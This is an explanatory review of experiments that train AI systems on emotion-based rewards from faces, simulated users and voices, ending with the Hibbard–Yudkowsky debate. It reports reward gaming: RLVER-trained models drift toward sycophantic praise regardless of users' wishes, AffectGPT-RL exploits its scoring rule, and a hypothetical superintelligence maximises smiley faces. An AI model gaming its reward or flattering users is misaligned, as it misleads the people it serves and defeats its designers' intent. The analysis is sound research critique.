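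The experiment's main tests, on an 8-by-8 maze and a small taxi game, used a program as the observer, so they provide much less evidence about faces than the experiment's description suggests. In the maze, the program gave +1 whenever the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. Only a demonstration with a car robot used a real person's face. Software classified the person's expression, and the system converted the result into positive or negative feedback. Cui and colleagues point out that this conversion was predefined and not adjusted to the task.

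*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey of the field, also objects to the simulated observers, because a program that measures the distance to the goal doesn't give feedback the way people do. Real people tend to give too much positive feedback, they judge an action partly by how well the agent has been doing, and their standards change over time. The survey describes the improvement over earlier methods as slight.

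### Sketches that made people smile

Jaques and colleagues also used named emotions, but they checked what the emotions meant for their task before they trained anything. They worked with Sketch RNN, a program that draws cats, crabs and other common things stroke by stroke. Each drawing starts as a list of 128 numbers, and changing the numbers changes the drawing. The experiment had four stages:

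1. In a pilot, 7 people looked at 30 sketches and rated their quality while a webcam recorded their expressions.
2. Another 28 people looked at 334 sketches, and the team stored their expressions alongside the 128 numbers behind each sketch.
3. One neural network learned to predict viewers' expressions from the numbers. A second learned to adjust any starting list so that the first would predict better expressions.
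4. New viewers compared the adjusted drawings with those of the original program, in random order and without knowing which was which.

In the pilot, rated quality correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55). It correlated negatively with sadness (−0.41) and with concentration (−0.58), which the detector recognised from frowning. The team therefore trained for more contentment and amusement and less concentration and sadness.

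The correlation of 0.58 is much higher than the 0.30 that Durán and Fernández-Dols found between felt and shown intensity, but the two probably measure different things. The significance levels that Jaques and colleagues report fit a sample of 30 data points, which suggests that they averaged the viewers' expressions for each sketch. Averaging removes a lot of individual variation, so it would be harder to tell one viewer's opinion from one face. With only 30 sketches, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 0.28 to 0.78.

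Training on people's faces improved the sketches. Among 76 new viewers, the adjusted sketches produced more amusement and less sadness, though both differences only just reached significance. Stronger evidence came from a test that didn't depend on a face detector. When 79 people chose between pairs of sketches, they preferred the adjusted one 2,843 times (62%) and the original 1,770 times.

The size of this success is uncertain for two reasons. Each person made about 60 choices, and the team's test treated all of them as independent, so it overstates how certain the result is. The team also compared the new model only with the original. Sketch RNN sometimes drew scribbles, so almost any training that steered it away from them would have pleased people. Comparing the new model with one trained on shuffled expressions would have shown how much of the gain came from the faces. The team could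 also have trained a model on ratings to test whether using faces had any advantage.

The recordings also show one user smiling broadly at a drawing that was no better than a scribble, and scoring high on contentment and amusement. The training data would then wrongly give a high value to the 128 numbers that produced the scribble. With only 63 to 69 examples for each kind of object, a few such smiles could distort the training. Measuring viewers against their own average doesn't correct for amusement at a single bad drawing.

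People also looked sadder (a correlation of 0.25) and seemed to concentrate less (−0.16) the more sketches they had already seen. These effects are small, accounting for about 6% and 2.5% of the variation, but systematic. If the fractions tutor always leaves the hardest topic until last, tired faces will count against its explanations of that topic however many students it teaches. Randomising the order would fix this for sketches, but a maths course has to teach some topics before others.

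After training, the program tended to draw cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers, apparently because viewers smiled more at them. These may be better drawings, or they may just make people smile more, which raises doubt about the sixth premise.

### Learning what a face means from button presses

Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, had an agent learn for itself what its user's expressions meant. They used a simulated gripper, inspired by prosthetic arms, that had to choose the grip its user wanted for an object and then move forward to grasp it. When the gripper made a mistake, the user pressed a button, which gave a reward of −5 and returned the gripper to the start.

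The team compared an agent that received the identities of the object and the current grip with a face-reading agent that received only the positions of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. The face-reading agent learned from the button presses which positions tended to come before a penalty. When each of 15 rounds used a new object, the face-reading agent needed 137 button presses on average, and the other needed 624. The face-reading agent had learned to try the grips one after another until the user's expression showed approval.

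This is a clever solution, but the agent could not learn which grip suited which object because it received no information about the objects. The comparison was also lopsided, since the other agent received only a label for each object, and that label never appeared again. In the simplest setting, with two grips, the agent without access to the face did better.

The experiment had a single, well-trained user, whom the team had asked to be as expressive as possible and to use simple, repeatable expressions. These were closer to deliberate signals than to natural reactions. Still, the experiment shows the advantage of learning what expressions mean. A user who consistently scowled for "yes" and smiled for "no" could have trained the gripper just as well, whereas a system with fixed meanings would have learned the opposite of what the user wanted.

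Veeriah developed the idea in a master's thesis, *Beyond Clever Hans* (Veeraiah, 2017). Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was right only when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer. People grew tense as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he had learned to stop when they relaxed. The thesis uses Hans as a model for machines that learn from people's reactions. Veeriah argues that because body language varies between people and cultures, a machine that assigns it fixed meanings forces users to adapt their reactions to the designer's choices, while a machine that learns from occasional button presses can adapt to each user. This is a good argument against fixed mappings, but the gripper had a limitation similar to that of Hans, who had learned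 when to stop tapping without learning to add.

Li and colleagues tested learned mappings on far more people. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes training a Super Mario character by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The team kept data from 498. Only the keys trained Mario, because the team thought it too difficult to read faces accurately and in real time in a museum, but they told about half the participants that happy and sad faces would train him too. They also showed some participants a leaderboard that ranked them against the family or friends playing in the same room.

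They later trained a neural network to predict which key a person had pressed, using two seconds of video around each of about 207,000 keypresses. They tested it on people who were not in the training data. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| | Not told to use their faces | Told to use their faces |
|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 66% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

The best result came from people who were competing with relatives and trying to show their feelings. A student alone at home is more like the people in the top left cell, whose faces were the hardest to read.

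To test whether Mario could learn from faces alone, the team replayed the recorded sessions and replaced each keypress with the network's prediction. In the condition with 78% accuracy, Mario scored around 10 points, compared with about 20 when the replay used the actual keypresses, also reduced to positive or negative. In the other three conditions, the predictions were only a little better than random feedback. Even 20 points is low, since completing a level earns 100. One reason is that many trainers moved on to teaching Mario things like picking up mushrooms, which earn no points.

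The replay also left out the hardest part of the attribution problem, which is telling whether a person is judging the agent at all. The network made predictions only for moments when the person had pressed a key, so it only had to predict whether the judgment was positive or negative. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone might smile for reasons unrelated to the agent, and they leave open whether faces help when nobody presses a key. People also watched the Mario trained by their key presses, so no one saw or could react to the behavior of a Mario trained on faces.

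### Paying people to care about a taxi

Cui and colleagues wanted reactions from people who weren't trying to teach, so they told participants only that the team would record their reactions for research. Participants didn't press keys to give feedback, so the team tied their pay to the taxi's earnings as another way to tell which reactions meant approval.

Each of the 17 participants, mostly computer science students, received $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants chose their own vehicle, which didn't affect how it drove but might make them care more about it. The taxi switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so participants often had reason to be annoyed. The team knew the true reward for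 every event, and the money gave participants a reason to want the taxi to earn a high reward.

Before relying on a network, the team checked whether people could do the task. Six of the researchers watched one recording from each participant next to a disguised version of the game, in which colours hid what the objects were. They then tried to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst using the participant's reactions. The team scored each ranking with Kendall's τ:

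τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ number of pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and guessing averages 0. The six averaged 0.21, which means they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly. The best score was 0.57, or 78% of pairs, and it was the only one clearly better than guessing. Another scored −0.18. The faces evidently contained some information about the rewards, but most of the experiment's designers couldn't reliably extract it.

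For the reaction mapping, the team extracted action units and head movements with OpenFace 2.0, an earlier version of the toolkit described at the start. They also calculated how fast the head was moving back and forth, to help the network recognise nods and shakes. The version that worked best used only video from the event onwards and gave a probability for each of the three rewards. It received no information about the game, so that the team could try the same mapping on another task.

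The network's training involved some human interpretation. Two of the researchers had marked gestures in the videos and noted whether each looked positive, negative or neutral, and the network was also trained to predict these annotations. Without them, the mapping still did better than guessing, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.02 instead of 0.002).

The marks also showed that participants smiled a lot, but their smiles had no strong connection with either gains or losses. Lowered brows tended to follow losses, and nods tended to follow gains. Cui and colleagues say the result for smiles contradicts several earlier studies that treated smiles as positive, including Arakawa's, Li's and Veeriah's. The criticism fits Arakawa's fixed conversion but is less fair to the other two, whose systems learned from button presses what each facial expression meant.

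The sketch experiment seems to conflict with this result, since amusement there was associated with better sketches. Both results can be right, because people can be amused by success or failure. A good cartoon cat is amusing, and some people are also amused when a taxi drives into a parked car, even though the crash costs them money. Others may smile in frustration, as the students did when Hoque and Picard's web form rejected their answers. A designer would have to find out what smiles mean for each task before using them as a reward.

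### From reactions to better driving

The taxi could already plan a route, and used the observer's face only to learn which objects to aim for. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three kinds of object, and the agent started with equal probabilities for all six. After each event it updated these probabilities with Bayes' theorem. For example, if the taxi hit a roadblock, the network might read the observer's face as 50% likely to mean −5, 30% likely to mean −1 and 20% likely to mean +6. The two assignments in which a roadblock is worth −5 would then each rise from 17% to 25%, while the two in which it is worth −1 would each fall to 15% and the two in which it is worth +6 would each fall to 10%. The agent then drove as well as it could under the most probable assignment until the next reaction.

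Ten new people each took part in one live test session. In nine of the sessions, the taxi earned more than a random driver would. In seven, it finished with the most probability on assignments that put passengers first, which would happen by chance in about a third of sessions. It became confident of this in only three. The pandemic had forced the team to run the sessions informally at home with unpaid friends, and Cui and colleagues suspect that the lack of pay made the results worse. They may be right, in which case the results are encouraging. Still, the group was small and unusual, and the system only had to find the right answer among six, which is much easier than learning to explain fractions.

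The team then tried the mapping on a robot arm that sorted drinks cans from other rubbish. Fourteen of the original participants each watched the arm make seven short movements from a set of eight, and again earned money when it got things right. The team used the mapping to score how positive each viewer looked during each movement, then averaged the scores across viewers. The resulting ranking of the eight movements had a τ of 0.70 with the true ranking. The three highest-scoring movements all involved a can, but the one with the yellow can came sixth, behind those with a red bottle and a brown box.

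A τ of 0.70 is a strong result for faces, but it depends on pooling people's reactions. It supports using a group's reactions to evaluate finished pieces of work against each other, but is weaker evidence that a robot could learn from the one person in front of it.

The team also tried to predict less immediate quantities from faces, such as whether an action was the best one available or how much it would earn in the long run. None of those models did better on new data than always predicting the average. Cui and colleagues think this may be because neighbouring moments look almost the same on video but have different correct answers. Their mapping could detect that something good or bad had just happened, but not whether the taxi was making good decisions. The designer of a tutor cares mostly about whether its decisions are good, because a student may need several frustrating minutes to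 understand why one half is the same as two quarters.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Searches of recent preprints found no robot or language model trained on people's faces in 2025 or 2026. A company could have trained one without publishing the results. The published work on faces has mostly turned to the more modest goal of detecting that a robot has made a mistake.

Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, filmed people from below with two small infrared cameras on a neckband, which can keep filming as the wearer moves around. Participants watched 30 short videos, 10 of robots failing, 10 of people failing and 10 in which nothing went wrong. The team trained software on reactions from 25 people to tell whether a viewer was watching a failure. It did better than software that used OpenFace or ordinary video, and worked especially well when it had been trained on other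 reactions from the same person. The researchers knew exactly when each failure happened and trained the software on the moments after it, so here too the software didn't have to detect from the face when something had gone wrong.

*Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) found that software could also recognise when a robot was failing repeatedly. This would help a tutor, since a third confusing explanation in a row calls for a different response from the first. However, the study did not test its models on people who were not in the training data.

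Other researchers have used implicit feedback that doesn't come from the face. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used brain signals to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles. The arm learned about as well as it did from a detailed reward the researchers wrote by hand. Chang and colleagues went on to train eight language models with their mouse and gaze data, and the answers improved nearly three times as much as they did with feedback based on text alone. Of the studies in this group, theirs comes closest to training a chatbot through a webcam. Combining gaze with facial movement could also help with attribution, because gaze shows whether the student was looking at the explanation when the frown appeared.

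### What the experimenters supplied

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers gave the software a good deal of help in deciding what a face was about.

| Experiment | People whose faces the system used | How it knew what they were reacting to | What it learned from faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arakawa and colleagues | An observer in a demonstration | It assumed the last few moves | Which way to explore a maze |
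| Jaques and colleagues | 28 viewers | One sketch was on the screen | How to adjust drawings, from one batch of data |
| Veeriah and colleagues | One trained user | The user responded to each grip on purpose | When to go ahead |
| Li and colleagues | 498 museum visitors | A keypress marked the moment | How to play Mario, in a replay |
| Cui and colleagues, taxi | 17 for training, 10 live | The taxi had just hit or collected something | Which of six reward assignments was right |

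Cui and colleagues point out that in ordinary settings, a system would also have to work out whether a reaction concerned the agent at all. None of these studies has shown that a system can do this. The fractions tutor could copy the sketch experiment and average a student's expression over a whole explanation, which would at least avoid attributing a reaction to the wrong sentence. But an explanation can last several minutes, and in that time the student may also react to something unrelated, such as a sibling.

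A reaction mapping needs no emotion categories, and it can learn that nods matter more than smiles if that is true in the data. It relies on a record of what happened instead of strangers' guesses about emotions. However, the designer needs a task in which the true reward is already known and people care about it. The taxi mapping learned how students look when they win or lose a few dollars, and a ten-year-old who finally understands a fraction may not look the same. The mapping was tested on new people with the old task in the live taxi sessions, and on the original people with a new task in the robot arm experiment. No one tested it on new people and a new task together, as a tutor would require.

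The experiments also involved very little optimisation. Jaques and colleagues trained on only one batch of reactions. The live taxi had a single session with each person, the gripper had 15 rounds, and the Mario agent trained on faces only in replay. The robot language tutor ran for two months, but it adjusted only how it encouraged the children. A commercial tutor might train on millions of faces, change its behaviour, and then train again on reactions to the new behaviour. We can't tell from these studies whether the link between faces and good work would hold under such repeated training.

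The last difficulty is that students may not know whether an explanation is right. People watching the taxi knew the rules and saw each gain or loss as it happened, and people looking at sketches knew which ones they liked. But a student who hears a friendly, confident and wrong explanation of fractions may nod all the way through it. Hans, likewise, could not answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. The designer could try Cui and colleagues' method, giving students a short quiz after every explanation and paying them for their scores. The mapping might then learn which expressions go with real understanding, if any do. But the designer would then have a quiz score for each explanation, and for those students the score would be a better reward than anything the mapping could predict from their faces.

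## Emotion rewards from simulated users, text and voice

Researchers and companies have also trained language and voice models on emotion scores that need no camera. The score can come from a second language model that plays the user, from emotion labels for text, or from people who listen to recordings. These methods depend on whether the source of the score is a good guide to how real users would react, rather than on whether happy people smile.

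### A language model plays the user

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), trained a small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort people. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users, following scripts that gave each one a personality, a recent problem and a hidden wish for the conversation, such as receiving sincere praise.

The scripts cover academic stress among other troubles, so the method would suit a relative of the fractions tutor. Imagine a simulated student who has failed a fractions test after studying all weekend and secretly wants praise for the effort. The student and the numbers here are invented, but the steps are those of RLVER:

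1. The student's emotion score stands at 50 out of 100, and the student complains about the test.
2. The model in training replies with an explanation of common denominators.
3. DeepSeek-V3 works out what the reply was trying to express, whether it fits the hidden wish, what the student is now thinking and how the reply made the student feel.
4. It then picks a change between −10 and +10. The explanation doesn't fit the wish, so it picks −4 and the score falls to 46.
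5. A second prompt makes DeepSeek-V3 write the student's next message, in a mood that suits the new score.

The conversation ends when the score reaches 100 or falls to about zero, or after a set number of replies. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so if the model switches to praising the weekend's work and the score finishes at 74, the reward is 0.74. Praise scores higher than explaining the mathematics here only because of the script. A script about a student who wanted help with the method could have rewarded the explanation.

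This setup removes the attribution problem because the simulated student has no outside distractions, such as a phone or a noisy sibling, and the prompt covers only how the latest reply changed the student's mood. A single score also avoids the dispute over emotion categories, but it mixes the student's enjoyment of the conversation with their engagement.

Wang and colleagues tried two training methods on 500 scripts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes replies more likely when they lead to a higher reward than expected, and limits how much each update can change the model. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), they ran four conversations per script and compared each conversation's reward with the group's average. They also trained some models to write out their reasoning before each reply.

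The evaluation used 100 new scripts and a separate set of everyday chats. A conversation succeeded if the simulated user's score reached 100 and failed if it ended below 10.

| Model | Emotional support score | Succeeded | Failed | Everyday chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
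| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |

The best version scored almost as high as GPT-4o, a much larger model of the time, at emotional support. It was still nearly 19 points behind in everyday chat, so much of what it learned was therefore specific to the kind of conversation it was trained on. It kept most of its other skills, and its score on a set of maths problems fell only from 77.8 to 76.6.

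The main weakness of the result is that DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the test, and their hidden wishes came from the same eight types as in training. A language model also gave the separate ratings for qualities such as empathy and insight. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to please an unhappy person played by DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the emotion score correlates strongly with an established relationship questionnaire and with ratings of empathy. This supports the score as a measure, but it doesn't show that the correlation holds after a model has been trained to raise the score.

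### What went wrong in training

Models that didn't write out their reasoning tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you". Under PPO, such a model also went through what Wang and colleagues call a catastrophic collapse. Its final score on a sample of 30 test conversations was 56.7, against 79.7 for the version with reasoning. The team also checked whether the models were earning more reward by writing longer replies, and found that length did not explain the gains.

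Models trained with a stricter simulated user performed worse. This version revealed less about its feelings and raised its score only when a reply addressed its hidden wish. It reacted positively to 33% of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the original. The PPO model with reasoning scored 66.4 after training with the strict user, compared with 79.2 after training with the original, and the one without reasoning scored 19.8 with the strict user. Models trained with the easier users did better even when tested with strict ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict user gives a weak model too few successes to learn from.

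That explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues note a drawback of the easier user, which may respond well to general encouragement that has nothing to do with its wish. By their count, 250 of the 500 training scripts described users who wanted advice, analysis or help reflecting on what had happened. Yet the trained models came to use much more praise and empathy, while advice and problem analysis stayed rare. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), the PPO model with reasoning moved from about −4.5 to about +4.

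Wang and colleagues present this as progress towards genuine empathy, and describe advice and analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward discouraged. But if half the users wanted advice or analysis, a model that rarely offers either may have learned that encouragement earns a high reward from DeepSeek-V3 regardless of the wish in the script. In another 66 scripts, the user wanted to hear that they were not at fault. Rewarding the model for granting this wish encourages sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) whenever the user was partly to blame.

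### What "verifiable" can mean

In maths training, a verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the model's answer with a known one, so the result doesn't depend on who checks it. Wang and colleagues use "verifiable" for a score that follows from the script through written steps, so a reader can see why it changed. They also call the score deterministic, and hope this transparency will prevent the exploits that affect ordinary learned rewards.

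A score can be wrong even when its calculation is open to inspection. DeepSeek-V3, a trained neural network, generates both the score and the reasons given for it. An auditor could confirm that the software recorded −4, or rerun the prompt to see whether it gives −4 again. But nobody could confirm that −4 was correct, because the student was simulated and there was no real mood to compare it with.

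The hidden wish is a better basis for checking because the script states it in words, so people could read a conversation and judge whether the reply addressed it. Giving a reply 1 if it met the wish and 0 if it didn't would be closer to what "verifiable" means in maths, though readers would still disagree about some replies. It would also make the emotion score unnecessary.

The most doubtful premise is that RLVER's training transfers to real users. RLVER needs DeepSeek-V3 to simulate upset people accurately, though it doesn't need a detector that works through a cheap webcam. Researchers could test the simulation by asking volunteers to talk to the model and report their mood after every reply, then having DeepSeek-V3 predict the same mood changes from the transcript. If DeepSeek-V3 predicted +6 for replies that left people unmoved, the training would be rewarding the wrong replies.

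### Comparing replies to the same message

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents LUSTER, a system for conversations in which the user wants to get something done, such as booking a hotel. LUSTER first learns to imitate human operators, then trains with a simulated user. Because a user may be unhappy about bad news however well the system delivers it, the reward depends on how each reply changes the simulated user's emotion compared with other possible replies.

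At a given point in the conversation, LUSTER generates several replies to the same message. The simulated user reacts to each with a new message and an emotion from a fixed list of seven, which includes "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "fearful". The software converts a positive emotion to +1, a neutral one to 0 and a negative one to −1. It then calculates what Feng and colleagues call the emotion advantage:

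emotion advantage = (score for this reply − average score for all the replies) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary. Here is the calculation for two invented situations with four replies each:

| Situation | Reactions to the four replies | Scores | Emotion advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hotel fits the request | One neutral, three dissatisfied | 0, −1, −1, −1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
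| The booking has gone through | Three satisfied, one neutral | +1, +1, +1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

In the first situation the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the reply that left the user neutral receives a reward of (0 + 0.75) ÷ 0.43, or 1.73. In the second, a neutral reaction receives −1.73, because the other three replies left the user satisfied. The raw score would be 0 in both cases. Comparing replies within one context separates the quality of the reply from the effect of the situation, so a system can receive a good reward for breaking bad news tactfully. The software discards a set when all its replies produce the same reaction, because there is nothing to compare.

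Only a simulator can compare replies from exactly the same moment, because it can return to that moment and try another reply. A real student can hear a first explanation of common denominators only once. Measuring each student against their own average, as Jaques and colleagues did, doesn't correct for the effect of reaching a dull topic in the lesson. A designer working with real students could randomly assign different explanations at the same point in the lesson and compare group averages, but this would take far more data.

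The calculation also discards how much better one reply is than another. If one of two replies satisfies the user and the other leaves them dissatisfied, the advantages are +1 and −1, and they stay the same if the better reply only leaves the user neutral. If frightened and abusive users both count as negative, the three-point scale doesn't distinguish them either, although they need different replies.

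LUSTER also receives a reward for completing the user's task. Feng and colleagues argue that pleasantness and task success don't guarantee each other. Like the task reward in Arakawa's maze experiment, LUSTER's gives the system a goal that doesn't depend on the emotion score.

In tests that included conversations with people, training on emotion improved task success and users' sentiment ratings overall, but had mixed effects on how accurately the system conveyed information. The differences appeared mainly in how the system repaired misunderstandings, asked for clarification and closed conversations. Because people took part, this is better evidence than RLVER's that a reward from simulated users can help real ones. But the method relies on a fixed list of emotions and assumes that annotations of text are a good guide to how users feel.

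### Rewarding an emotion or rewarding its recognition

In many papers that combine emotion with reinforcement learning, the reward does not measure the user's happiness. AffectGPT-RL, described earlier, was rewarded for naming the emotions that annotators had seen in a video. If a student is frustrated, such a system gets full reward for answering "frustrated", while a tutor trained to improve the student's emotion would get a low reward.

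The two rewards also create different incentives. A recogniser's reward depends only on matching the label, so cheering the student up doesn't increase it. The recogniser can still exploit the scoring rule, as AffectGPT-RL did with its long lists of emotion words, but this doesn't change the student's mood. A tutor rewarded for the student's emotion can increase its reward by improving the student's mood, either with a clearer explanation or with an easier question.

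The term "verifiable" better describes the reward for emotion recognition, because software can compare the model's answer with an existing label. The label may misidentify the feeling, but it doesn't depend on the model being trained.

LUSTER first learns from annotated examples to label the user's emotion, and is then rewarded for the emotion that its reply produces. Success at the first step doesn't show whether the second step works.

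### What Hume AI claims for voice

Hume AI has made some of the most explicit commercial claims about emotion rewards. In March 2024 it announced a voice assistant, the Empathic Voice Interface, and claimed that the assistant learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". In *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface*, the company's founder, Alan Cowen, argued that human ratings and instructions are superficial and error-prone, and that AI should learn directly from "proxies of human happiness".

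The announcement does not give a formula for the reward or any measure of whether users became happier. It also does not specify whether a user's reaction would be used to retrain the model or only to shape its next reply. A caller may sound relieved because a refund has arrived rather than because the assistant spoke well, so rewards based on voices depend on the relevance premise as much as rewards based on faces do.

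Another Hume product, which comes closer to a reaction mapping, learns from customers' recordings to predict an outcome they care about, using expression and language. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* claims that one such model, which used the voice, made 2.8 times fewer errors than language alone when classifying the quality of customer support calls. The ratio is hard to interpret without the error rates, since it could mean a drop from 28% to 10% or from 2.8% to 1%.

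By 2026, Hume AI was describing a different kind of reward, based on how people hear the audio. The company argues in *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* that developers need this reward because instructions such as "sound empathetic" produce the same generic warmth in every situation. Human raters would judge, for each turn of a conversation, whether the delivery suited the moment and whether the response acknowledged what the user's voice had conveyed. Hume wants to keep this reward separate from the task reward, so that a model can't make up for abandoning the task by sounding warm.

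This reward measures how listeners perceive the AI's own performance. It avoids much of the trouble with emotion labels, because a synthetic voice has no feelings for listeners to misjudge. Raters have a harder time judging whether the response acknowledged the user's feelings, since they must first guess what those feelings were. The plan also relies on human ratings, which Cowen had criticised two years earlier, although he was discussing AI training in general, not ratings of vocal delivery.

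Hume has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the data and tools. In January, Hume AI (2026) announced that Cowen had joined Google, which had licensed some of Hume's technology. Hume also said it was supplying partners with a reinforcement-learning "voice gym" for training voice models.

On 6 October 2026, Hume AI published *Behind Hume's Expression Measurement Models for Face and Voice*, a post on the science, development and evaluation of its new software for measuring expression. According to *Expression Measurement*, the software scores each stretch of speech against up to 413 expressions and 190 vocal qualities, and each face against 48 expressions and 27 visible features such as a smile. The company recommends using scores for individual clips for both evaluation and training. It acknowledges in *About the Science*, though, that expressions "aren't direct windows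 into the human mind".

### Who has checked the voice claims

No independent test appears to have shown that training on Hume's scores makes users happier. The company closed its previous measurement service in June 2026, so outside tests of that version would be weak evidence about the new one. In an early comparison, carried by Ben's Bites, Forbes told both the voice assistant and ChatGPT Plus, "My dog died this morning". The wording of their replies was nearly identical. The comparison used only one prompt and did not cover how the replies sounded, so it shows at most that a model can respond sympathetically without analysing a voice.

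Training data is another reason for caution. NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy* explains that developers have traditionally hired actors to produce stereotyped expressions, such as shouting for anger. Voice data made this way has the same weakness as posed faces. Hume's data is broader. Ben's Bites reports that it comes from more than a million participants in 30 countries and includes people's own reports of how they reacted to videos. Other companies' accuracy figures can be as hard to assess. Valence AI reports 92% accuracy at detecting emotion in speech, but Biometric Update's *The rise of emotion as a trust signal* notes that the figure comes from the company's internal benchmarks.

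Hume's own research gives reason for caution about automated rewards. For Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), the company compared trained human raters with AI models that judge recorded speech. The two agreed most on matters with a clear answer, such as pronunciation, and less on subjective ones. The AI judges sometimes seemed to infer emotion from the words instead of the sound. Hume sells human evaluation and so benefits from this conclusion, but the problem is plausible. In one of Hume's illustrations, the software gives a caller who says "I've been on hold for twenty minutes" a score of 0.68 for frustration, an emotion anyone could guess from a transcript.

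An outside researcher could test whether the frustration score depends on words or tone by having people say a complaint in a cheerful voice and a neutral sentence in a strained one. If the score depended on the words, a voice model trained to lower it could succeed by steering callers away from complaints, without learning to recognize frustration in their voices.

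## What optimising for a happy face would produce

The sixth premise is that more smiles will still mean better explanations once a developer rewards the tutor for smiles. The reward changes the tutor, and students may start to smile at it for different reasons. No published experiment with faces has trained a system long enough to test this premise. But people have argued about the question since at least 2001, and language models trained on other signs of approval provide some evidence.

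### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed making very capable machines safe by rewarding them for human happiness. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because they are ambiguous, and he worried that an intelligent machine would search them for loopholes. He wanted machines to care about people instead, and suggested two stages. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what they had learned into more intelligent machines as a reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards, perhaps together with measures such as health and wealth.

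Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He wanted the machine to act like a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

The fractions tutor uses the simplest part of this proposal, a fixed detector that supplies the reward. It leaves out the predictions of future happiness and the other measures, and uses a single number instead.

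### A galaxy of tiny smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the proposal would be catastrophic. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes an early form of the objection, in which the machine could satisfy its reward with a euphoric drug or with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. In the better-known version, from a book chapter that Yudkowsky drafted in 2006, the machine fills the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces. The argument runs as follows:

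1. The recogniser learns from examples. People label some of them happy and others not, and the software finds a rule that fits the labels.
2. Many rules fit the same examples but disagree about things unlike any of them. One rule might count only smiling people, and another anything with two dots above an upturned curve.
3. While the machine is weak it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has occasion to label one "not happy".
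4. The machine does whatever raises the recogniser's output. At first the best way to do that is to please people, so the design appears to work.
5. A machine that can build almost anything will build whatever earns the most reward from the available matter. If its rule counts tiny faces, it makes tiny faces, and the reward from them outweighs any penalty for the frowns of real people.

For the second step, Yudkowsky relies on a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to find camouflaged tanks. The training photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so either the tanks or the weather could be used to classify every photograph correctly, and the network learned to recognise the weather.

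Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about the chapter in June 2006 on public mailing lists. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the scenario contradicted itself because it required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. Even simple neural networks could learn that difference. In an email of 5 June, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation of the idea. Hibbard had also argued in 2003 that intelligence enriches simple values. For example, a baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, then comes to understand her as a person. Hibbard valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but this had never made him consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

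Yudkowsky answered on 12 June 2006, in *Re: Two draft papers*, that telling two things apart is easy, because any two different pictures are different strings of ones and zeros. The important question is which one the reward counts as positive, and the pictures don't contain that information. A machine could know that a molecular smiley face is not a person and still earn reward for making the smiley face. It also wouldn't notice the designers' mistake and correct it for them. In an earlier email, Yudkowsky objected to picturing the AI as a reader who can hand the code back if it does the wrong thing, because the AI is the code.

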